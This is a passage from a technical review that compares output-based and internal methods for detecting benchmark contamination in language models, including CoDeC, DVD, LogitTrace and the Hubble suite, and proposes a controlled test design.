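The 55% cut-off is lenient because the paper uses the thresholds that worked best on the test questions. With thresholds chosen this way on 100 contaminated and 100 clean questions, an uninformative score would average about 54%. A few of the successes for perplexity and Min-k% may therefore be luck, but those near 100% can't be.

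Perplexity also compared well with LogitTrace on questions in their original wording. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it flagged 96.1% of the contaminated questions and 3.8% of the clean ones, while LogitTrace flagged 89.4% and 5.6%. LogitTrace's advantage was on rephrased questions, so the case for examining a model's internals is strongest there, although LogitTrace's question sets may not be comparable.

CoDeC is a different output-based test, for whole datasets. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure how confidently a model predicts the text of a question, then place another question from the same dataset in front of it and measure again. The extra example usually helps if the dataset is new to the model. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt recall. The score is the share of questions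 on which confidence falls:

score = (number of questions with Δ < 0) / (number of questions)

where Δ is the average log-probability with the example minus the average without it. If confidence falls on 85 of 100 questions, the score is 85%.

Across 13 models, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 to 0.896 for three simpler methods. But the unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so date and source could again explain part of the result. A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence. When Zawalski and colleagues trained four models on chosen datasets, the CoDeC score on each dataset rose above 90%.

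CoDeC can't identify which questions leaked. Fine-tuning on part of MMLU also produced high scores on MMLU questions outside the training data. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data, since closely related data can have the same effect. They treat scores above 80% as a warning and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. This has an advantage over using one threshold for every dataset, because differences between datasets don't affect the comparison.

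For paraphrased questions, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, sample 50 answers from the model and score each one by its 20 least likely tokens:

D = (sum of the log-probabilities of those tokens) / (length of the answer)

The detector's output is the variance of D over the 50 answers. The idea is that a contaminated model sometimes follows a memorised solution and sometimes departs from it, so D jumps between two levels. In an invented example with four answers, D values of −0.4, −0.4, −1.6 and −1.6 have a variance of 0.36, while values of −0.9, −0.9, −1.1 and −1.1 have a variance of 0.01.

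Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on rewritten questions from Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). DVD had an AUROC between 0.667 and 0.771 and beat every baseline in 15 of 16 settings. Perplexity scored between 0.370 and 0.572.

There are two reasons for caution. First, some of the rewritten questions have new numbers and therefore new answers, so a model trained on them may have learned a method instead of memorising an answer. Second, the loss detector's AUROC on SuperGPQA was between 0.333 and 0.409 for every Qwen model. If the contaminated and clean questions were exchangeable, training on paraphrases should normally push the AUROC above 0.5. Either the rewritten training questions made the original answers less likely, or the two sets already differed before training. Running DVD on the untuned models would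 help show which explanation is right. If DVD's AUROC is already about 0.7 on those models, it isn't detecting contamination.

### When few questions are contaminated

The earlier example, with 48 correct flags and 57 false alarms, showed that most flags can be wrong when contamination is rare. The share of flags that are correct is called precision:

precision = p · t / (p · t + (1 − p) · f)

with p, t and f as in the flag-rate formula: the contaminated share, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. LogitTrace's rates on rephrased questions in Qwen2.5-7B, 63.1% and 2.2%, give the following averages for a benchmark of 1,000 questions:

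| Contaminated questions | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 63.1 | 19.8 | 76% |
| 10 (1%) | 6.3 | 21.8 | 22% |

He et al. report a precision of 98.3% for this test. By the same formula, that precision implies that about two thirds of their test questions were contaminated, a much larger share than an auditor should expect in an ordinary benchmark.

When contamination is rare, precision also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. With 1% of questions contaminated, precision would be 39% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 11% at a rate of 5%. If an auditor measures a false-alarm rate of 2.2% on 300 clean questions, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, so a useful estimate of precision may need thousands of clean questions.

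### A fair test

A test that avoids these problems would start before the models are trained:

1. Collect questions that are not in the training data, and assign each one at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 times.
2. Train one model with these insertions and a matched model without them.
3. Give both models the same further training, including GRPO, and save checkpoints before and after.
4. Fit the detector and choose its threshold on some of these model pairs.
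5. Test it, without changes, on new questions and on model pairs trained with other random seeds, data and architectures.
6. Report the detection rate at each exposure level and the false-alarm rate, alongside results for perplexity, Min-k% and a text-only classifier.

The matched model shows which differences come from exposure. Suppose a detector gives these average scores:

| | Inserted questions | Withheld questions |
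|---|---|---|
| Contaminated model | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Matched clean model | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The inserted questions score 0.25 higher than the withheld ones in the contaminated model and no higher in the clean model, so the difference comes from exposure. The withheld questions also score 0.05 higher in the contaminated model than in the clean one. This is a side effect of training on the inserted questions, which a comparison within one model would not show.

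*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole et al., 2025) provides open models that meet much of this design for pretraining. The main models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, each come in a standard version and a version with inserted text. The insertions include questions from MMLU and PIQA, randomly assigned to appear between 0 and 256 times. The researchers first removed matching documents from the rest of the training data, so the counts are reliable. Other versions contain paraphrases, or insertions from only one part of training. Text that appeared only in the first quarter of training was forgotten by the end, so a detector's sensitivity may depend on when a leak occurred as well as on the number of copies.

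The suite already provides figures that an internal detector should beat. These are AUROCs for MMLU questions in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies of each question | Loss | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.628 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.857 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.994 |

With one copy, simple detectors perform close to chance, as does Liu and colleagues' probe, so there is room for a better method. With 64 copies, loss alone separates the questions perfectly. Braun's probe found no reliable signal at 50 copies, although in a smaller model and on a different benchmark. Computing the loss on Braun's PIQA questions would show whether the probe missed a signal that a much simpler test can detect.

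Hubble covers only part of the problem, because its insertions happen during pretraining and none of its test sets consists of competition mathematics. To test detectors for fine-tuned models, researchers would have to fine-tune both versions themselves, with and without further leaked questions. They would also have to add problems the models can sometimes solve, since a model learns little from GRPO with a correctness reward on questions it always fails.

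Probes, LogitTrace and the other internal methods need open weights, or a developer who grants access to them. CoDeC and DVD need only token probabilities, and CDD needs only sampled text. Without access to the weights, outside auditors of a closed model are limited to output-based tests like these.
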